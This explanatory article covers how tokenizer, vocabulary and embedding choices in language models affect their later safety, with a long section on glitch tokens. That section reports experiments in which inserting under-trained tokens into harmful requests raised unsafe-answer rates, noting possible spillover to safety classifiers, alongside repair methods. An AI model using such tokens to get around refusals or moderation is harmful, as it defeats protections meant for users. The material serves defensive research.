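# Early design choices in language models that later affect safety

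## Which decisions are fixed early, and why they are hard to undo

A large language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a document or conversation and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software picks one piece, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Chatbots, coding assistants and agents that carry out long tasks on a computer all work this way.

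Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the network learns from a very large body of text. In post-training, developers teach it to hold a conversation, use tools and decline some requests. They then put it inside a product. Before pre-training starts, they have to decide how to cut text into pieces, how many different pieces to use, and how wide and deep to make the network. Engineers mostly make these decisions for speed, memory or convenience, and often reuse an earlier model's choices. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, observe that most discussion of how to cut up text is about performance, although the choice also affects fairness, stability and security.

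### From a sentence to an answer

A network operates on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or sometimes single bytes. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The tokenizer of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, cuts "Look at the" into "Look", " at" and " the", with each space attached to the front of the word that follows. In its vocabulary, " at" is number 379 and " the" is number 262. These examples come from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a written version of a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The cuts can fall in odd places. In the same lecture, the number 127 is one token, while 677 and 804 are two tokens each.

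The model uses the token numbers only to look up rows in a table, as *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes. This table, called the embedding matrix, holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every entry in the vocabulary. In gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, each vector has 2,880 numbers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

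The three vectors then pass through the network's layers, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120b. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector at " the" comes to reflect the whole phrase. Out of the last layer comes a vector *h*, again 2,880 numbers long. The output matrix, which also has one row per vocabulary entry, turns *h* into scores. The score of token *i* is the dot product of its row *w<sub>i</sub>* with *h* (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results), and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

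*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*w<sub>i</sub>* · *h*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*w<sub>j</sub>* · *h*)

Say the software picks " sky". It adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the procedure for the next one, until the model produces a reserved token that marks the end of the answer. So all text enters the network through the embedding matrix and leaves through the output matrix, and both matrices have rows only for the entries of one particular vocabulary.

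### A vocabulary built by hand

Developers usually build the list of tokens with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it so that translation systems could handle words outside their training text. BPE starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new piece. The only number a developer has to choose is the number of merges. The final vocabulary size is that number plus the size of the starting alphabet.

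Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, a documentation page from the company behind a widely used software library, begins an example small enough to finish by hand. Its corpus has five words: hug (10 times), pug (5), pun (12), bun (4) and hugs (5). The alphabet is b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The pair u + g occurs in hug, pug and hugs, which makes 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 times, more than any other pair, so "ug" becomes the eighth entry. The full run looks like this:

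| Merge | Pair | Count | New entry | The five words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |
| 4 | p + un | 12 | pun | hug, p·ug, pun, b·un, hug·s |
| 5 | p + ug | 5 | pug | hug, pug, pun, b·un, hug·s |
| 6 | hug + s | 5 | hugs | hug, pug, pun, b·un, hugs |
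| 7 | b + un | 4 | bun | hug, pug, pun, bun, hugs |

(Merges 5 and 6 tie, and their order is arbitrary.)

The vocabulary now has 14 entries, and five of them are enough to write the whole corpus. The other nine, the seven letters and the fragments "ug" and "un", remain because BPE never deletes an entry after building a longer one from it. In the tokenized corpus, "hug" appears many times as a single token, and "ug" never appears as a token. But the tokenizer can still produce "ug". If a user types "bugs", it applies its merges in order and returns "b", "ug" and "s", none of which appeared as tokens in the training data.

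Real vocabularies also contain leftover fragments like these. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found that GPT-2's vocabulary includes "TheNitrome", which is left over from the username "TheNitromeFan". Some of these fragments are "glitch tokens", which make a model misbehave.

The toy vocabulary also allows several token sequences for the same text. For example, "hug" could be hug, h + ug, or h + u + g. The tokenizer always returns the single token, and the sequence it returns for a text is called the canonical tokenization. Someone with direct access to the model can feed in one of the other sequences instead.

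WordPiece, the method behind Google's BERT models, merges pairs as BPE does, but it ranks them by dividing each pair's count by the counts of its two parts, so on these five words it would join g and s first. Unigram instead starts with a large set of candidate pieces and removes those that contribute least to fitting the training text. Byte-level tokenizers start from the 256 possible values of a byte, so they can represent any character in any script. GPT-2 adds 50,000 merges to those bytes, while Google's ByT5 adds none and has a vocabulary of only 259.

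Developers usually also set rules for splitting text before any merging starts. For instance, most tokenizers split at spaces. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that this prevents "New York" from ever becoming one token, however common it is.

### What a large vocabulary costs

A larger vocabulary splits a page into fewer tokens, so the model needs less computation to process a given text. But every entry needs a row in the embedding matrix and, in most large models, another in the output matrix. Both gpt-oss models have 201,088 entries and use vectors of 2,880 numbers, so each matrix holds 579 million parameters. Together the two matrices make up the 1.16 billion parameters that OpenAI lists for them, which is 1% of gpt-oss-120b and 5.5% of the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

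The share is much larger in very small models. *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tests for tokenizers, uses a model with 1.27 billion parameters, and the two matrices have 197 million each, close to a third of the total. This makes it appealing to tie the embeddings, which means using one matrix for both purposes. Tying reduced the smallest model in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) from 153 million parameters to about 102 million.

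This reason mostly goes away for very large models. In *Solar Open Technical Report*, which describes a model from the South Korean company Upstage, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider the overhead of the embedding table negligible above 100 billion parameters, which makes large vocabularies attractive. Some vocabularies have grown a good deal. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists 151,936 entries for a 2023 model in the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 248,320 for a 2026 one.

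### Why the tokenizer is so hard to change

A tokenizer is hard to change after training because the network's weights depend on it, even though the file itself is small and can be replaced in seconds. Training adjusted row 262 of GPT-2's embedding matrix to represent " the", and all the later layers adapted to vectors of that kind. Another tokenizer will almost certainly assign 262 to a different piece of text, so the network would receive the wrong vectors at nearly every position. The thorough fix is to retrain the model from the start, but OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Researchers have found ways to convert a finished model with less computation, though the developer still has to test the result again.

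Adding entries to a model's vocabulary is easier than changing how it splits text. Alqahtani and colleagues mention an Arabic project that extended the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 from 32,000 to 61,000 entries. But expansion keeps all the old entries, including any flaws in them.

Once a model exists, other models come to depend on its vocabulary. Upstage initialized Solar Open 2, a model of 250 billion parameters, partly with weights from its predecessor, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) names an identical vocabulary as a precondition for carrying over the embedding and output weights. A laboratory that wants to reuse these weights has to keep its tokenizer. Developers also reuse existing tokenizers for other models, including tokenizers from other organisations. Meta used GPT-2's tokenizer for its OPT models, and the research group EleutherAI used the tokenizer of its GPT-NeoX-20B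 for the later Pythia models. If a laboratory fine-tunes one of its language models into a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers, the classifier also inherits that model's vocabulary, including its gaps and leftovers.

Prices and tools also depend on the tokenizer, since companies charge by the token. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with an updated tokenizer, it kept the price at $5 per million input tokens but warned that the same text could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. At the upper end, a text that used to cost $5 to send costs $6.75. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison, who had built a tool for counting Claude's tokens, reported a factor of 1.46 on one long prompt. As far as he could tell, this was the first Claude model to change the tokenizer. Later releases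 have kept the new one. According to Anthropic's *Token counting*, six models in the Fable and Mythos lines share it, and customers moving from older models should recount their requests under both tokenizers.

Companies change tokenizers only when they release a new model, and rarely even then. OpenAI's vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens has lasted from GPT-4o to GPT-6. Alqahtani and colleagues criticize this habit, but accept reuse as a sensible default where compatibility or engineering time matters most. They object because the developer pays for a new tokenizer once, whereas a poorly suited one splits text into more tokens, which makes every request slower and more expensive for as long as the model is in service.

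### From hardest to easiest to reverse

Other choices are less stubborn. Roughly in order, with the hardest to reverse at the top:

| Choice | When developers fix it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer and vocabulary | Before pre-training | New embedding and output matrices, usually a whole new model; new token counts for every customer |
| Architecture (layers, vector length, tied or separate matrices) | Before pre-training | Usually a new training run |
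| Context window | During training | More training on long texts, within what the architecture allows |
| Chat template | In post-training | A new round of post-training, and an update to all software that formats conversations |
| Harness settings, including compaction | After release | An edit to a setting |

The tokenizer ranks above the architecture because it affects more outside the model. Customers don't need to know how many layers a network has, but they notice when a new tokenizer makes the same document cost a third more.

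The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. It depends on the architecture, but developers can extend it. OpenAI extended gpt-oss's window to 131,072 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales how the network represents token positions. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens. How much text fits also depends on the tokenizer. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 1.35 times as many tokens, a window of the same size holds about a quarter less text.

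A chat template is the fixed format that marks who says what in a conversation. OpenAI's template for gpt-oss, called harmony, uses special tokens (reserved vocabulary entries) to show where each message begins and ends. Every message also has a role, and OpenAI trained the models to settle conflicts between instructions by rank: system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. "Channels" separate the model's reasoning from the answer that users see.

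The chat template is somewhat hard to place in the order of decisions. Developers can reteach the meaning of the roles in a new round of post-training, but the template's special tokens are part of the vocabulary, which is usually chosen before pretraining. OpenAI handled this by adding the tokens that its harmony format needs to an existing vocabulary and using the extended tokenizer in all stages of training.

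The harness, at the bottom of the table, is the software around a model that runs its tools and manages its context. It also handles compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* defines as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary that the model writes. An application's developer can choose when this happens, keep the most recent turns word for word, and write a new summary prompt if the default one leaves out something that matters later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built compaction into its testing software, Inspect. UK AISI's *Compaction* says that it starts by default when a conversation fills 90% of the context window, and that the threshold, the summarizing model and the prompt are ordinary parameters. Decisions about compaction are therefore made late and are easy to undo, but compaction belongs among these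 choices because any task that runs long enough will need it to fit within a limited context window.

In one product line, early decisions stayed in place while later ones changed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes what customers must adjust when they move from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. The price per million input tokens fell from $10 to $8, the older computer-control tool stopped working on most platforms, and software can no longer alter earlier parts of a conversation and then send the model's old reasoning back with it. The tokenizer and the context window did not change.

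### What counts as safety, and what to ask of each choice

"Safety" here covers five properties of a model in use. It refuses harmful requests. It follows the instructions it has received, even late in a long task. Its protections are as strong in languages such as Yoruba as they are in English. It continues to behave as intended when given hostile input, such as text written to get around its training. And where it reasons before answering, people can read and check that reasoning. Laboratories already test for some of these properties. OpenAI, for example, reports separate results for gpt-oss on disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts that aim to get round a refusal) and the ranking of instructions. Cost and general ability are discussed only where they affect one of the five properties.

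For any early choice, we can ask what the developers chose and why, what followed from it, and how strong the evidence is that this choice, rather than something else, caused the effect.

The biggest difficulty is isolating the effect of an early choice. On an exam professionally translated into 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting scored 85.9% in Spanish and 62.4% in Yoruba. The gap could come from the tokenizer, if it splits Yoruba words into more pieces, or from the much smaller amount of Yoruba text to learn from, and scores from a single model cannot separate the two explanations. Comparing models from different companies doesn't help much either. Altıntaş and colleagues warn against judging the tokenizers of Qwen 3 and Llama 3 by the two models' performance, since the models also differ in training data, length of training and architecture. They instead trained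 14 models that are identical except for the tokenizer. Such evidence is expensive, and for many early choices nobody has produced it. In those cases there may be a plausible mechanism and a model whose behavior fits it, which is a reason to suspect the early choice but falls well short of a measurement of its effect.

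## Glitch tokens: vocabulary entries the model hardly saw in training

Glitch tokens are easier to trace to an early design choice than most faults in a language model, because each is a single vocabulary entry whose origin researchers can often find. Two participants in a training program for AI safety researchers found the best-known ones by accident in January 2023, while studying how GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, represent words. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe how they sorted the 50,257 token vectors into clusters, which mostly held words of related meaning, and looked up the token nearest each centre to see what the cluster was about. The same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", turned up in run after run, with no visible connection to the clusters.

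### What the models did with the strings

Rumbelow and Watkins found no explanation in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT, which repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every entry in the vocabulary, one at a time, and it repeated most of them correctly. After a second round with ChatGPT, 374 entries still hadn't been repeated correctly. Of these, 241 were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The other 133 produced stranger results, in which GPT-3 said it couldn't hear the user, spelled out an unrelated word letter by letter, or replied "You're a jerk." Some prompts gave different answers on different tries, even at the setting where the software always picks the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations were almost equally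 probable, so tiny rounding errors changed which one ranked highest.

It would be natural to suppose that the models failed because the strings look odd. A follow-up experiment makes this unlikely. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, showed GPT-2 and GPT-J three examples of a string and its exact copy, then gave them a fourth string to copy. They used 85 anomalous tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits:

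| Model | Anomalous tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-J copied every nonsense string, which its tokenizer had split into ordinary tokens, but failed to copy four fifths of the anomalous tokens. The model can therefore copy meaningless text but not certain entries in its own vocabulary.

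The strings turned out to have mundane origins. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are Reddit users who posted frequently in r/counting, a forum where people count upwards together. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" comes from the software behind a web shop, other strings come from the log files of computer games, and " Leilan" is a character in the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. *An examination of GPT-2's boring yet effective glitch* reports that the smallest GPT-2, given only " Leilan", produces repetitive text about gaming, religion and mythology. The model had evidently learned something about the name, so "under-trained" is often a better word for these entries than "untrained".

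### How an entry misses its training

The usual explanation starts from the fact that developers build the vocabulary and train the model in two separate steps, often on different text.

Developers first build the vocabulary by running BPE on a sample of text, where a username that appears on a very large number of forum posts can become a single entry. They then assemble the text for training the model, which they usually filter more carefully. Rumbelow and Watkins suspect that this step removed much of the forum and log-file text. The username stays in the vocabulary but hardly ever occurs in the training text, so its row in the embedding matrix stays close to its initial value or shrinks towards zero. When someone later types the username, the tokenizer converts it to that entry, and the network receives a vector that it never learned to handle.

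Leftover fragments such as " TheNitrome" can be absent from the model's training data even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. If the text contains the fragment only as part of " TheNitromeFan", the tokenizer always returns the longer entry, so the model is never trained on the fragment. Rumbelow and Watkins found groups of such nested entries. For example, "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" contains four smaller entries that also cause abnormal output.

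A single document can also accidentally add permanent entries to the vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, published the text on which they trained their tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could look up where individual entries came from. Several long entries came from one document that illustrates the maximum length of a variable name in Java, and some Swiss German words came from a single file of solutions to a Wordle game.

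### The first counts

Two groups published systematic surveys of glitch tokens in the spring of 2024. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, published about a month before Land and Bartolo's paper, examined 182,517 tokens from seven models and sorted the failures into types. It also introduced GlitchHunter, a detector that relies on glitch tokens having embedding vectors that tend to lie close together. In tests on eight models, up to 99.44% of the tokens GlitchHunter flagged were real glitch tokens, but on average it found only 63.20% of the glitch tokens in a model.

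Land and Bartolo covered more model families. They ranked each model's entries by how untrained their embedding weights looked, then tested the most suspicious 2%. The test prompts repeat a pattern that makes an ordinary token almost certain to come next. They confirmed an entry as undertrained only if the model gave it a probability below 1% in every prompt. For one model, OLMo, they also tested all 49,575 eligible entries and confirmed 191. Of those, 175 were in the most suspicious 2%, so testing only that group missed few.

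Confirmed entries typically made up 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary, though a few models exceeded that. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tested entries failed, equal to 1.6% of the vocabulary. Because so many failed, there are probably more below the 2% cutoff, so the count for this model is best read as a minimum.

Their results also allow a check on the explanation, since several models share a tokenizer but not their training data:

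| Model | Tokenizer | Relation of the model's training data to the tokenizer's | Confirmed entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | Closer | 67 (0.13%) |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | Further removed | 103 (0.20%) |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | Further removed | 200 (0.40%) |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | The same | 10 (0.02%) |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | Different | 178 (0.35%) |

(Land and Bartolo list 178 for OLMo here and 175 in the comparison above.)

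The pattern fits the explanation. GPT-NeoX, whose developers trained the tokenizer and model on the same text, has very few confirmed entries. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has almost eighteen times as many. " SolidGoldMagikarp" fails the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, so whether an entry is a glitch token depends on the model. The models also differ in size and design, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but it is hard to see what else would make the count rise under both tokenizers when the training data changes.

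Reusing tokenizers also makes glitch tokens easy to find in models whose weights are secret. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokenizer with several open models, so Land and Bartolo tested OpenAI's models on strings that had failed in the open ones. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these strings. For Anthropic's Claude 2.1, they had only a published tokenizer. They tested long entries contained in even longer ones, and some of these caused problems too. None of them affected the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

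### Why the 2026 figures are so much larger

Two 2026 papers from a group around Kunsheng Tang at the University of Science and Technology of China report glitch tokens on a much larger scale. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the USENIX Security conference, introduced GlitchQuiz, three tests in which the model has to repeat a token, spell it out and count its characters. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ran these tests on every vocabulary entry of ten open models and counted an entry as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three. By this standard, the share of glitch tokens ranges from 11.86% of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% in Mistral-7B.

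It would be a mistake to conclude that vocabularies got twenty times worse in two years. The two surveys include some closely related models, with vocabularies of the same size, and their counts can be set side by side:

| Models (2024 survey / 2026 survey) | Land and Bartolo's test | GlitchQuiz, repetition only | GlitchQuiz, any of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B / Llama 3.1 8B | 556 (0.4%) | 11,733 (9.1%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
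| Llama 3 70B / Llama 3.1 70B | 462 (0.4%) | 10,049 (7.8%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 / v0.2 | 53 (0.2%) | 3,058 (9.6%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |

The spelling and counting tests account for much of the difference. Across all ten models, Tang and colleagues list 265,098 tokens that fail at least one test, but only 146,079 that fail repetition. Counting only repetition failures removes 45% of the glitch tokens, and those that remain make up between 6.8% and 9.6% of each vocabulary.

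That is still far above 1%, and the rest of the gap probably comes from how the two groups test repetition. Land and Bartolo use prompts that make repetition as easy as possible, and they count an entry only if it fails all of them. GlitchQuiz prompts the model once and requires an exact copy, so a model that turns "bsite" into "website" fails. The 2026 survey also includes entries that hold only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo set aside. GlitchMiner, another recent detector, also tests repetition, but it uses gradients to search for likely failures instead of testing every entry, so its counts wouldn't be directly comparable with GlitchQuiz's either.

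Another reason to doubt that most of these entries are under-trained is that larger models fail on fewer of them. The two Llama models have the same vocabulary, yet the 8B model fails on 22,026 entries and the 70B model on 15,878. Google's Gemma models show the same pattern, with 48,287 failures in the smaller model and 36,045 in the larger. If missing training data explained most failures, a larger model shouldn't avoid so many of them. Some of the failures GlitchQuiz finds must come from limited skill at copying, spelling or counting. On counting, Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80 to 88% of each vocabulary passes, so failures depend on the token and not only on a general weakness. Both can be true, because a model may know a long token well and still miscount its letters.

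The broader definition picks out entries that cause errors in ordinary use. In one GlitchPatch example, a model asked about "fort awesome" describes a library of icons, but asked about "fortawesome" it describes a game about building forts. The researchers also sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and placed them in questions about named things, sentences to copy, and computer code. The models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. Such tokens matter much less on standard benchmarks because only 1.9% of the questions contain one.

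### Repair by respelling

One way to repair a glitch token is to delete the merge rule that creates it, so that the model receives the two smaller pieces instead. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B, both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. The change repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens respectively, but it also broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal tokens, which are far more numerous.

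Deleting a glitch token's merge rule can break other words, because BPE builds long tokens out of shorter ones. In the five-word corpus used earlier, the tokenizer makes "hug" by joining "h" and "ug", so deleting the rule for "ug" would also stop it from making "hug". The glitch token "rastructure" in Qwen's vocabulary rarely appears alone, but the tokenizer needs it to build "Infrastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", "Infrastructure" splits into three pieces, and the model fails the tests on a word it used to handle.

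GlitchPatch works on the tokenizer's output and leaves the tokenizer itself unchanged. It replaces each known glitch token with a sequence of other vocabulary entries that spells exactly the same text. The rule for "rastructure" applies only where that string appears as a token, so "Infrastructure" keeps its own token.

The hard part is choosing the replacement, since a long token can have dozens of alternative spellings. Simply splitting it into the two pieces it came from repairs 38 to 44% on the three models where the group tried this. GlitchPatch instead searches the whole vocabulary for sequences made only of normal tokens, ranks them by a cheap estimate, and tests the best eight on the model. For a glitch token *g* and a replacement *p*, it computes

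*U*(*g*, *p*) = *N*<sub>fix</sub> / *m* − κ · *N*<sub>reg</sub> / *m*<sub>+</sub> − λ · Δ / *B*

Here *m* is the number of test questions (12), and *m*<sub>+</sub> is how many of them the model answers correctly with the original token. *N*<sub>fix</sub> counts wrong answers that become right, *N*<sub>reg</sub> counts right answers that become wrong, and Δ is the number of extra tokens, capped at *B* = 8. The weights are κ = 2 and λ = 0.02.

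Suppose a model answers 4 of the 12 questions correctly with the original token. A replacement that fixes 7 of the other 8, breaks none and adds 2 tokens scores 7/12 − 0 − 0.005, or about 0.58. If it also broke one of the four correct answers, it would lose 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 and drop to 0.08, just above the threshold of 0.05. The scoring thus heavily penalizes replacements that make any answer worse. A replacement must also pass three other checks, and the best remaining one must then pass four more questions before it is used.

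On average, the method repaired 85.1% of the glitch tokens and cut the share of failing entries from 14.88% to 2.27%. It doesn't change normal tokens, so they cannot get worse when tested alone. Building the list of replacements took 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, far less than retraining a model would take.

The method doesn't work for about 5% of Qwen's glitch tokens, mostly short pieces and single bytes, because they have no alternative spelling. A developer has to rebuild the list after any change to the model's weights, including fine-tuning. The method also changes only the model's input, so the faulty entry keeps its row in the output matrix.

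Other repairs work inside the model, and their reported success depends on who measures it. *GlitchProber* (2024), which corrects the model's internal activity as it runs, reported repairing 50.06% of glitch tokens, but Tang and colleagues measured 24.63%. *GlitchCleaner*, which adds small trained branches to some layers, reported 86.88%, and they measured 70.73%. GlitchPatch's 85.1% also comes from its own developers, so it is reasonable to expect a lower figure from an outside test. The group did check that the methods rank the same under narrower definitions of a glitch token. Among tokens that fail at repetition, for example, GlitchPatch repairs 82.2%.

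### Do glitch tokens make models less safe?

A model that garbles a product name is unreliable, but that alone isn't a safety failure in the sense used here. A glitch token might also weaken a model's refusals, which would be more serious. Post-training teaches a model to decline harmful requests made of ordinary tokens, and an unfamiliar vector in the middle of such a request might keep the model from declining it. Land and Bartolo raised this risk in 2024 but did not measure it.

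The GlitchPatch paper has a measurement. The group wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, with a randomly chosen glitch token in each, and had another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judge the answers:

| Model | Unsafe answers before repair | Unsafe answers after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 6.1% |

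Tang and colleagues don't report how often the same requests got unsafe answers without a glitch token, so we can't use 23.4% to measure how glitch tokens affect refusals. If the rate without them were 5%, glitch tokens would have made unsafe answers more than four times as common, but if it were 20%, they would hardly matter.

The "after" column is a partial substitute. Repair leaves the text of each request unchanged and alters only the token numbers the model receives, yet the unsafe share falls by 17 percentage points. The wording can't explain that drop, so it is fairly good evidence that the tokens themselves contribute something.

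However, cutting any word into unusual pieces might change how often a model refuses, and the group didn't try the same swap on ordinary words. The other repair methods give the link some further support, since better repair mostly goes with fewer unsafe answers. GlitchProber, which repaired the fewest tokens, left 21.2% of answers unsafe, and GlitchCleaner left 15.6%. The exception is GlitchEdit, the group's earlier method, which adjusts the embedding vectors of the faulty entries. It repaired fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner (58.4% against 70.7%) but left only 8.8% of answers unsafe. Tang and colleagues describe GlitchEdit as targeting unsafe behavior directly, which may explain this result.

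In the abstract of the earlier USENIX paper, Tang and colleagues report a much higher starting point, with GlitchEdit reducing the average unsafe rate from 96.36% to 2.87%. The GlitchPatch experiment starts from 23.4%, although the group says it follows the same protocol. A gap that large suggests that the two experiments differ in the models, the requests or the choice of tokens. The USENIX abstract doesn't give a rate for requests without glitch tokens either. It says that the effect carries over between model families and to commercial and moderation systems, and that the group informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The effect on moderation systems matters because one faulty entry could affect both a model and its safety classifier if they share a vocabulary.

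A fairly small experiment would mostly settle whether glitch tokens weaken refusals. A laboratory could test the same harmful requests unchanged, with a glitch token added, and with a rare but well-trained word added in the same place. The difference in refusals between the last two would be the effect of the glitch token. Until someone publishes that comparison, the link is plausible and partly supported, but its size is unknown.

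### The reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

The GlitchPatch paper states that glitch tokens persist in current models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the evidence for these two is much weaker than for the ten open models.

For GPT-6, the paper cites one bug report on OpenAI's user forum, about an answer that repeated itself without end. This doesn't show that GPT-6 has glitch tokens, because models also loop for other reasons. In *Chatgpt 4.5 has bug where it generates infinite responses*, a user describes the same kind of loop after an ordinary request for a letter. Nonsensical output can have other causes too. When ChatGPT produced meaningless word sequences in February 2024, the cause was a fault in the software that runs the model on certain graphics processors, according to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024). GPT-6 may well have glitch tokens, though, because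 it still uses the vocabulary of GPT-4o, in which Land and Bartolo found under-trained entries.

The Claude Opus 5 reports describe a real and odd behavior, but probably not one caused by glitch tokens. The paper's source, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, is a forum post about a short message that announces some text and then stops at a dash. The model often writes the missing text instead of asking for it. When readers tried to reproduce this, one saw it about 70% of the time, while another failed in more than 30 tries on Anthropic's website and succeeded only through the API. *What Claude Saw Below* describes the same trick, which again depends on the message seeming unfinished.

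The most careful test comes from a hobbyist's blog. Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 "-* (2026) reports 649 calls to the model through Amazon's service and 720 through Anthropic's. A Markdown divider or heading sign on its own was enough to make Claude write stories, essays and technical documents, while an HTML tag for the same kind of divider had no effect. The Markdown marks are extremely common in web text, so they must have appeared many times in the training data. With no system prompt, Claude wrote a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. With a short system prompt telling it that it was chatting with a user, it did so in none of 24 and instead asked what the user meant. A system prompt can't repair an under-trained embedding vector, so the more likely fault is that the model sometimes fails to detect whether a user's message has ended.

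## Sharing one matrix for input and output embeddings

An under-trained token leaves a different trace inside a model depending on whether the developers tied the input and output embeddings.

### Why small models share the matrix

Tying mainly saves parameters, and the share saved shrinks quickly as models grow. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that tying would remove 25.8 million of the 70 million parameters in Pythia-70M, a very small research model with separate matrices. In the version with 2.8 billion parameters, it would save less than 5%. Alibaba follows this logic in its Qwen3 models, which have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and separate ones from 8 billion. Other developers don't vary the choice with size. Google's Gemma models all have tied embeddings, as *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*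 (2025) points out, while the OLMo 2 and 3 models all have separate ones.

Large models often keep the matrices separate because a shared matrix has to do two jobs. Lopardo and colleagues compared two published versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared (tied) matrix and one with separate matrices. After they aligned the matrices with the best linear map, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output matrix and 0.53 with the separate input matrix. They also trained a tied model and found that about 70% of the shared matrix's early training signal came from the output side. When they multiplied the input side's signal by five, the matrix shifted slightly towards the input pattern, as they expected, but the model didn't perform consistently better. They ran each setting only once, and the two published OLMo models also differ in training data, so the sizes of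 these effects are uncertain.

### What happens to a token that never occurs

During training, the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. As before, *h* is the state after the last layer, *w<sub>i</sub>* is token *i*'s output row and *p<sub>i</sub>* is its probability. Let *y<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if *i* is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the loss with respect to the row is (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)*h*, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the row to

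*w<sub>i</sub>* − η(*p<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)*h*

For the correct token, the bracket is negative, so the token's row moves towards *h*. For a token that never occurs, *y<sub>i</sub>* is always 0, so every step subtracts η*p<sub>i</sub>h* from its row. The variations in *h* between steps largely cancel, but the average internal state doesn't, so the row drifts in the direction opposite to that average. This gives the token a low score almost everywhere. All unused tokens drift in this same direction.

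If the embeddings are tied, this row is also the token's input vector. With separate matrices, the input vector gets a gradient only when the token occurs in the text, which this token never does. It therefore keeps its starting value unless the developers apply weight decay, a common rule that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies the vector by (1 − ηλ).

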